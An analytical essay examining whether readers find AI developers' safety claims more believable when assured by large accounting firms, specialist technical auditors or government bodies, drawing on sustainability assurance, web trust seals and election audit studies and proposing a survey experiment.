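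Expertise in AI could also reduce public trust in an auditor. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists* found that people viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they felt that AI science is causing unintended consequences. A technical auditor whose staff come from AI research could suffer from this association, whereas an accounting firm might avoid it. Readers may instead see people who test AI for dangers as critics of the field and trust them more, but the polls don't show which reaction is more likely.

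### Labels and seals on AI systems

A label or seal on an AI product resembles an assurer's name on a report, because it gives people a quick reason for trust without showing them the underlying work. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) cites one experiment in which trust labels made users trust AI more, and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, which found no evidence of an increase. Wischnewski also co-authored the 2025 paper.

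One proposed explanation is that labels work best on systems that people find moderately trustworthy and have less effect at either extreme. Bayes' rule gives a similar pattern. With the invented figures used earlier for a specialist technical auditor, a clean report should raise belief from 0.50 to 0.63, but only from 0.10 to 0.16 or from 0.90 to 0.94. Two experiments could therefore disagree just because one used a system that participants already strongly trusted or distrusted.

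Just Capital's poll suggests that many people's views of AI are already fixed. It asked about slowing or pausing development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. 55% said this would increase their trust in AI models, but only 17% said it would do so a lot. Of those who said it would make no difference, 43% said they would still distrust AI and 23% said they trusted it anyway. People are not very good at predicting their own reactions, but these answers suggest that no assurer is likely to win over the whole public.

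Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom work with AI, about labels that summarise a model's accuracy and energy use. Many liked the idea of a central, official or independent body issuing the labels, but struggled to say who it should be. Nearly half worried about bias, including that someone might bribe the issuer. One said a university's stamp would make a label seem more trustworthy. Another thought good performance and a clear explanation mattered more than the publisher's name.

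The interviewees volunteered through the researchers' networks, and 14 of the 16 were men, so their views can't be used to estimate public opinion. But they know far more about AI than the average poll respondent, and they still found it easier to describe the qualities of a good assurer than to name one. This makes the polls' support for "independent experts" look less solid.

Both label experiments measured trust in an AI system. This is related to belief in a checked claim, but a person could trust a chatbot with everyday questions and still doubt the developer's statement about its bioweapons tests. Brundage and colleagues write that research in several industries "consistently shows" that auditing makes organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting does, but the evidence on AI labels is less consistent.

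### Belief in a checked claim

Election researchers have come closer to measuring whether people believe something an auditor has checked. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues ran survey experiments on post-election audits with 2,000 Americans. They varied features of the audit, including who conducted it, and measured confidence in the election results. How officials carried out the audit affected confidence much more than what it found, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors.

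If readers of AI safety reports behave the same way, the choice of assurer could affect their belief more than the details of its findings. That would be worrying, because a finding that one required test was run on the wrong version of a model should matter a great deal, whoever reports it. However, most adults have some idea of what counting votes involves, and many have strong feelings about who won, while few know what a test for dangerous capabilities involves. Readers might therefore rely even more on the assurer's identity, or they might ignore the assurance altogether.

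Most of the AI research also studies the general public, while many of the intended readers of a safety report are professionals. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. In it, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to be more financially successful, but only 27% felt that they had in-house expertise on the subject. The paper argues for independent certification, so the Digital Trust Council, which produced it, has a reason to emphasise this lack of expertise. Still, investors who can't judge a model themselves would have to rely heavily on whoever checked it, and the survey figures don't show which assurers they would choose.

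Searches of the web and recent preprints found no published experiment that randomly assigns readers to see the same frontier safety report with a conclusion from either a large accounting firm or a specialist technical auditor. An unpublished one may exist, because the searches did not cover accounting researchers' working papers, which often circulate for years before publication. In political science, Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a 2025 conference paper, *Certifying Trust*, on how audits and ethics commitments influence public trust in AI, though the title does not mention different types of auditor.

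## Whether the sustainability findings carry over to frontier AI

The sustainability experiments are the best available substitute for a direct test on AI safety reports, but only if readers would treat the assurers of both kinds of report similarly. In those experiments, accounting firms did better than other assurers with some readers and about as well with other readers. Seven differences between sustainability and AI safety could widen or narrow that advantage.

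| Condition | Sustainability reports | AI safety reports | Likely effect on accounting firms' advantage | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity of criteria | Published frameworks, such as the GRI's | Mostly the developer's own framework | Smaller | Weak |
| Type of claim | Often a quantity, such as last year's emissions | Often a judgement about what a model could do | Smaller for claims about behaviour, about the same for claims about procedure | Moderate |
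| Speed of change | Usually one report a year | Models can change within weeks | Slightly smaller | Weak |
| Readers | Mainly investors | Investors, regulators, customers and the public | Smaller among AI experts, uncertain among the public | Weak |
| Familiar names | Big Four against consultants and engineering firms | Big Four against small testing groups | Larger | Moderate |
| Liability | Investors might sue a rich firm | Many of the people at risk have no contract with the assurer | Smaller outside investors | Weak |
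| Cost of a wrong conclusion | Usually a misleading figure | Possibly many deaths | Smaller | Weak |

"Moderate" means that experiments on other subjects point in the same direction. "Weak" means that the effect is plausible but largely untested.

### Criteria and the type of claim

When a company reports last year's energy use, an assurer can compare the figure with meter readings. But a developer that says its model cannot help a novice build a weapon is predicting what will happen when novices try.

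Accountants are trained to compare a claim with fixed criteria, so they should lose some of their advantage where those criteria are missing. Europe's first audits of online platforms suggest that their work is worse in such cases. However, readers may not know that the criteria are immature, and none of the sustainability experiments varied how mature the criteria were.

There is better evidence that the type of claim affects belief. The students who valued used cars gave an expert mechanic's estimate several times the weight of an ordinary driver's. Readers could easily see Deloitte as an expert when it checks a company's records but as a layperson when it judges a bioweapons test.

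The contents of sustainability and safety reports also overlap. Sustainability reports include promises about future emissions, and safety reports include many dates and test scores. A claim that a developer completed its required tests is more like a report of last year's energy use than a prediction about weapons, so the sustainability findings are more likely to apply to that claim than to the prediction.

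### Speed of change

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would combine periodic reviews of matters that change slowly, such as a company's governance, with automated monitoring of the model.

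Frequent model updates probably give testers who can examine each new version only a small advantage over a firm that visits once a year. An accounting firm could also sell continuous monitoring, and a testing group's report on an old model goes out of date just as quickly as an accounting firm's. Readers who lose track of the versions might even rely more on a familiar name.

### Readers and familiar names

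In the sustainability experiments, the preference for accountants varied between countries even among finance professionals, who deal with accountants regularly. An AI researcher is more likely to know METR's work and to wonder what an accounting firm could add.

Many corporate buyers already ask suppliers for SOC 2 reports, so they are used to accountants checking technical controls. But they may also employ engineers who would rather see test results.

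Most of the public probably knows Deloitte better than METR, which is the main reason to expect accounting firms to have a larger advantage in AI than in sustainability. The German bank directors knew what a technical control board was, but a reader who has never heard of METR can't give it credit for refusing developers' money.

### Liability and the cost of being wrong

The deep pockets explanation, that large firms appeal to readers because they can pay damages, is weaker for members of the public, who have no contract with the assurer, and hardly applies to a catastrophe. Careful readers may also notice if accounting firms protect themselves by confirming only narrow claims.

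The cost of a wrong conclusion affects how much belief a reader needs before acting. Suppose that relying on a true claim gains a reader one unit and relying on a false one costs c units. The reader should rely on the claim only if its probability of being true is above:

c / (1 + c)

The table applies this to the invented figures from earlier, in which belief was 0.60 with no assurer, 0.67 after a clean report from the accounting firm, 0.72 after one from the specialist and 0.80 after one from the joint team.

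| Cost of relying on a false claim (c) | Belief needed | Whose clean report is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | The reader doesn't need one |
| 2 | 0.67 | Any of the three, though the accounting firm's only just |
| 3 | 0.75 | The joint team's |
| 10 | 0.91 | Nobody's |

The choice of assurer changes this reader's decision only when the stakes are moderate. If the stakes are very high, the reader should want better access and deeper checks, not just a more reputable assurer. High stakes may also make people think harder and rely less on rules of thumb such as "the Big Four are reliable". In the British survey on AI certification, the government's lead came from uses in health and public safety, which suggests that people may turn to public bodies when mistakes are dangerous.

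### Accountants' seals on websites

Online shopping offers a test case between sustainability reporting and frontier AI, because accountants once competed with technical and consumer organisations to assure website practices that most shoppers could not check. In 1997 American and Canadian accounting bodies launched WebTrust, a seal that a website could display after an accountant had examined its practices. Its rivals included TRUSTe, a nonprofit's privacy seal, and BBBOnLine, from the Better Business Bureau.

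In *Webtrust (Version 3.0)*, Greenberg and Wong-On-Wing asked 217 American students which independent party they would trust most to provide a seal for each of four qualities of a website.

| Most trusted provider | Privacy | Security | Availability | Business practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in information technology | 21.2% | 35.5% | 50.7% | 28.1% |
| Government-appointed agency | 29.0% | 31.8% | 12.9% | 18.4% |
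| Better Business Bureau | 35.9% | 21.7% | 25.3% | 40.6% |
| Nonprofit organisation | 9.2% | 6.5% | 8.8% | 5.5% |
| Certified public accountants | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

For security, only seven of the 217 students chose accountants, while 77 chose technology experts. Accountants did best on business practices, the quality closest to their normal work, but still got only 15 votes. Technology experts did best on availability, meaning whether the site works. This is some of the clearest evidence that people want different assurers for different subjects.

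But the students were stating a preference, and each could name only one provider, so accountants could have been everyone's second choice and still scored zero. The label "experts in information technology" also implies expertise, as "independent experts" does in polls about AI, but METR's name does not.

*Empirical Examination Of Effects Of Web Assurance Seals* (Kim, 2013) came closer to measuring belief, and its results favoured accountants. In 2008, 302 students imagined buying a textbook from an unfamiliar website and rated how assured they felt from 0 to 100. Some saw seals only from non-accountants, such as TRUSTe and VeriSign, while others saw the same number of seals, half of them from accountants.

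| Number of seals | No accountants' seals | Half from accountants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 70 |
| 4 | 66 | 70 |
| 6 | 68 | 76 |

Kim did not test whether these differences were significant. In another part of the study, students' ratings had a standard deviation of about 33 points. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 165 people in each group to detect a 10-point difference reliably, and these differences were 4 to 10 points. The students had also just learned which seals came from accountants. Most real shoppers wouldn't know this, since only a quarter of the students had correctly identified WebTrust as an accountants' seal and almost half had thought TRUSTe was one.

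Very few people recognised WebTrust. Moores (2005), in *Do Consumers Understand the Role of Privacy Seals in E-Commerce?*, showed 143 students three real seals and a fake one called Web Shield, made from a stars-and-stripes picture in Microsoft clip art. Of these students, 42% said they recognised TRUSTe, 29% BBBOnLine and 15% the fake seal, about twice as many as recognised WebTrust.

The accountants' reputation evidently didn't carry over to a logo that most people couldn't connect with accountants. Even PwC's own seal, BetterWeb, had been seen by only 6% of Kim's students. An accounting firm that wants its name to make an AI safety claim more believable should therefore put that name where readers will see it, because few would recognize a new brand of certificate at first.

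*The effects of WebTrust assurance on consumers' web purchase decisions* reports an experiment that did vary the accounting firm. A seal from a big firm had more effect on people's willingness to buy than one from a smaller firm. This supports the idea that a Big Four name helps even on a technical subject, but the experiment compared accountants only with each other. Removing a seal also had more effect than adding one, so a developer could lose more by dropping its assurer than it gained by hiring one.

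Cybersecurity reports would be a closer comparison with AI safety reports than shopping websites. Experiments by Frank, Grenier and Pyzoha and by Perols and Murthy examine how investors respond to assurance of these reports and to news of a cyberattack. They mainly concern the effect of having assurance, so they offer little help in choosing between an accountant and a technical specialist.

### TRUSTe and the websites it certified

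Moores's students recognised the TRUSTe seal more often than any other, but *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that websites displaying it were less trustworthy than those that didn't. The evidence came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems visited websites, signed up for their emails and installed their software. SiteAdvisor marked a site as untrustworthy if, for example, the site sent a large number of emails or bundled unwanted advertising programs with its software.

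| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% |
| Not certified by TRUSTe | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| Holding BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

A shopper who knew these figures should have given a popular website a 97.5% chance of being trustworthy before noticing its TRUSTe seal, and a 94.6% chance after.

Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the operators whose sites most need to look trustworthy are the most eager to buy a seal. TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' descriptions of their own practices and took payment from the companies it certified. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Complex sites can fail more kinds of test than simple ones, but TRUSTe's members still did worse when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

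TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. It could also fairly object that SiteAdvisor tested for things the seal did not cover, since TRUSTe's rules were about privacy and did not limit how many emails a site could send. Edelman, who disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied in the paper that users seem to treat a seal as a sign of good practice in general. A reader who takes "the developer completed its tests" to mean "the model is safe" would be making the same mistake.

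The problem also seems to have grown with time. None of the 61 sites TRUSTe had certified by July 1998 was untrustworthy, judged by their later behaviour, but by January 2006 3.4% of about 1,550 were. Edelman suggests that honest early members gave the seal a good reputation, which less honest companies could then exploit while users were slow to notice. If the same happened in AI, an assurer's first few reports would be a poor guide to how far its name can be trusted ten years later.

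BBBOnLine checked applicants more carefully. Its members had a better record, but the difference was not statistically significant because only three of them failed. BBBOnLine also attracted few customers and eventually closed to new applicants.

Edelman's result is a warning about any assurer that readers recognise and that is paid by the companies it assures, which could include a Big Four firm as well as a testing group. It doesn't show that accountants would have chosen their clients better, because he did not test WebTrust. Making audits compulsory, as Illinois will, removes only part of the problem, because developers still choose their auditors.

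### Who audits an election

Election audits resemble AI safety assurance in that the organisation that ran the process may also check it. Jaffe and colleagues studied whether voters care. In one of their experiments, each participant chose three times which of two counties' election results they trusted more. The counties' audits varied at random in six features, including whether local officials, state officials or an outside contractor conducted them.

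People were more likely to choose a county if an outside contractor had conducted the audit. Audits by local or state officials had no clear effect. But publishing the results mattered most, and keeping them secret did the most harm. A developer might therefore gain more by letting its assurer publish in full than by hiring a more prestigious one.

The contractor's advantage also depended on politics. Republicans and independents strongly preferred an outside contractor, while Democrats trusted contractors less. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this to recent events such as the review of Arizona's votes after the 2020 election. Republican legislators there hired a company called Cyber Ninjas to conduct the review, and Democrats attacked it as partisan. AI assurers could acquire similar political reputations, especially a government institute that answers to a president with strong views on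 the industry.

The participants chose between two counties and also rated their confidence in each. Publishing the results and auditing more ballots still mattered in these ratings, but Jaffe and colleagues don't list the choice of auditor among the findings that also appeared there. People may pay more attention to who conducted an audit when they compare two audits than when they judge one, and a reader of an AI safety report normally sees only one assurer.

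In a separate experiment, telling people that auditors had checked a presidential election without changing the outcome had almost no effect on their confidence that the right candidate had won. Adding that one state had found a difference of 0.02% in the vote count raised their confidence slightly, by about 0.17 standard deviations, and a difference of 1% had a similar effect. Admitting a small error may make an audit sound more genuine. An assurer that reports a minor exception, such as one test finished a day late, might therefore be more convincing than one that reports none.

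Later studies have focused on how officials present an audit. In *Election Transparency*, Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,400 Florida voters and concluded that viewing audit results can raise confidence and that the format matters. In *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence*, a picture summarising an audit's process or results increased confidence in elections in the place it described. Neither study compared the effects of using different auditors.

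### The case for transfer

The best argument for applying the sustainability findings to AI is that readers face the same problem in both. They can't see the assurer's work and couldn't judge it if they did, so they rely on what they know about the assurer. The Big Four's names are familiar, and people associate them with checking what companies say. In the sustainability experiments, the other assurers were often specialists in the subject, yet no group of readers significantly preferred them. Readers of AI safety reports might not prefer AI specialists to accounting firms either.

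Much of the work that the Illinois law and the White House Accord require is procedural, and readers have little reason to doubt that an accounting firm can do it.

The rivals in those experiments were arguably weaker than METR would be among readers who follow AI closely. An unnamed consultant or a "non-audit firm" has no public record, whereas METR has published findings that embarrassed the companies it studied. Other readers may be as unfamiliar with METR as with the unnamed consultant, unless the report or a journalist explains what METR has done.

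### The case against transfer

The main reason to doubt that the sustainability findings carry over to frontier AI is that people's choice of assurer changes when the subject becomes technical. The students in Greenberg and Wong-On-Wing's study preferred technology experts to accountants by 11 to 1 on website security, and a model's ability to help hackers is at least as technical a subject. Readers who hear accountants' own doubts about assuring whole AI models will presumably share them.

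WebTrust's failure in the market adds little evidence about whom shoppers believed. By October 2004 it had about 40 recipients, compared with about 1,300 for TRUSTe, but companies may have chosen TRUSTe because it was cheap and easy to get. An accountant needed an estimated 50 to 100 hours to examine a website for WebTrust, while TRUSTe's cheapest seal cost $599. Edelman's findings also suggest that ease was part of TRUSTe's appeal.

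The students' preference is harder to dismiss, but it conflicts with Kim's ratings, and neither study is strong enough to outweigh the other. An accounting firm could also address the objection by working with technical specialists and naming them in its report.

The sustainability findings are therefore more likely to carry over when an investor reads that a developer completed its required tests than when an AI expert, or a buyer with expert staff, reads a claim about what the model can do. For the public, the Big Four's fame makes the findings more likely to carry over and the technical subject makes them less likely to, but we can't tell from current evidence which has more effect.

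### An experiment that would settle the question

The study needs one safety report from an invented developer, with only the assurance changing between versions. The report would claim that staff completed every test the developer's safety framework requires before they released the model. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to see no assurance or a clean conclusion from one of four assurers:

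- a large accounting firm
- a specialist technical auditor
- a government institute
- a joint team of an accounting firm and a technical specialist

Half of each assurer's readers would see a limited assurance conclusion and the other half a reasonable assurance conclusion, which makes nine versions. The wording at each level must be identical for every assurer, because otherwise the researchers couldn't tell whether readers were responding to the name or the wording. METR's conclusion would therefore be in accountants' language, which it wouldn't normally use.

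The study should name real assurers, because familiarity is part of what it tests. Each type of assurer should appear under at least two names, such as Deloitte and KPMG for accounting firms, so that the result doesn't depend on one firm's reputation.

The main question would be "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that the developer completed all the required tests?" This measures belief in a specific claim, unlike questions about approval or willingness to invest. Participants would then estimate how likely the assurer was to discover a false claim, to report one, and to pay compensation for a mistake. Their answers would show whether expertise, honesty or the ability to pay explained any difference in belief.

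The report should also contain a claim about the model's behaviour, such as that it gives novices no meaningful help in building a biological weapon, and the assurer's conclusion should cover that claim. Each participant would rate both this claim and the one about completed tests. If participants found the accounting firm more credible than the other assurers on the completed tests but less credible on the weapons claim, the type of claim would explain much of the disagreement in earlier research.

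In the invented figures used earlier, belief was 5 percentage points higher after a clean report from the specialist than after one from the accounting firm. If ratings vary as much as Kim's did, 5 points is about 0.15 standard deviations. Under the earlier sample-size formula, a study would need about 665 people in each group to detect that difference. Corporate buyers and AI experts are much harder to recruit, so researchers studying them would have to aim to detect larger differences.

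| Readers | People per assurer, and with no assurance | Total | Smallest difference the study could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 700 | 3,500 | 0.15 standard deviations, or about 5 points |
| Corporate buyers of AI | 180 | 900 | 0.30, or about 10 points |
| AI experts | 64 | 320 | 0.50, or about 16 points |

The study would need about 4,700 people. Finding 320 experts could be the hardest part. If experts responded as rarely as the German bank directors did, the researchers would have to contact about 4,000 of them.

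These figures apply to one comparison chosen in advance, between the accounting firm and the specialist technical auditor. Five groups allow ten comparisons, and testing all of them makes a false positive more likely. With a standard correction, the public sample could still detect differences of about 0.2 standard deviations. It could reliably detect whether an assurer's advantage depends on the level of assurance only if the advantage changed by about 0.3 standard deviations between levels.

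The researchers should keep everyone in the main analysis, including people who can't remember who the assurer was. Excluding them would exaggerate the effect, as the exclusions in the German experiment probably did. If 40% of readers ignore the assurer's name, a difference of 8 points among the rest becomes about 5 points overall, and a developer should care about the overall figure.

With 700 people per group, a measured difference of zero would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.4 points. The researchers could then conclude that the choice between an accounting firm and a specialist makes less than 5 points of difference to the public, a conclusion that small experiments finding "no effect" can't support.

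**A failure comes to light.** A week later, half the participants would learn that the developer had run one required test on an earlier version of the model and that the assurer, if there was one, had missed this. The other half would read neutral news about the developer. Everyone would then rate a similar claim in the developer's next report, with the same assurer. Comparing the two groups would separate the effect of learning about the failure from the effect of answering twice.

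If each participant's two ratings correlate at 0.7, the public sample could reliably detect a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations between two assurers' losses of trust. A famous firm might lose more trust because people expected more of it, or less because a long reputation can survive one mistake. A missed error mainly damages an assurer's reputation for expertise. A follow-up study could test whether hiding an error, which would damage an assurer's reputation for honesty, hurts an accounting firm more.

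The researchers would have to tell participants at the end that the failure was invented, since the assurers would be real. Jaffe and colleagues faced a similar problem and kept the errors in their imagined audits realistically small to avoid damaging confidence in actual elections.
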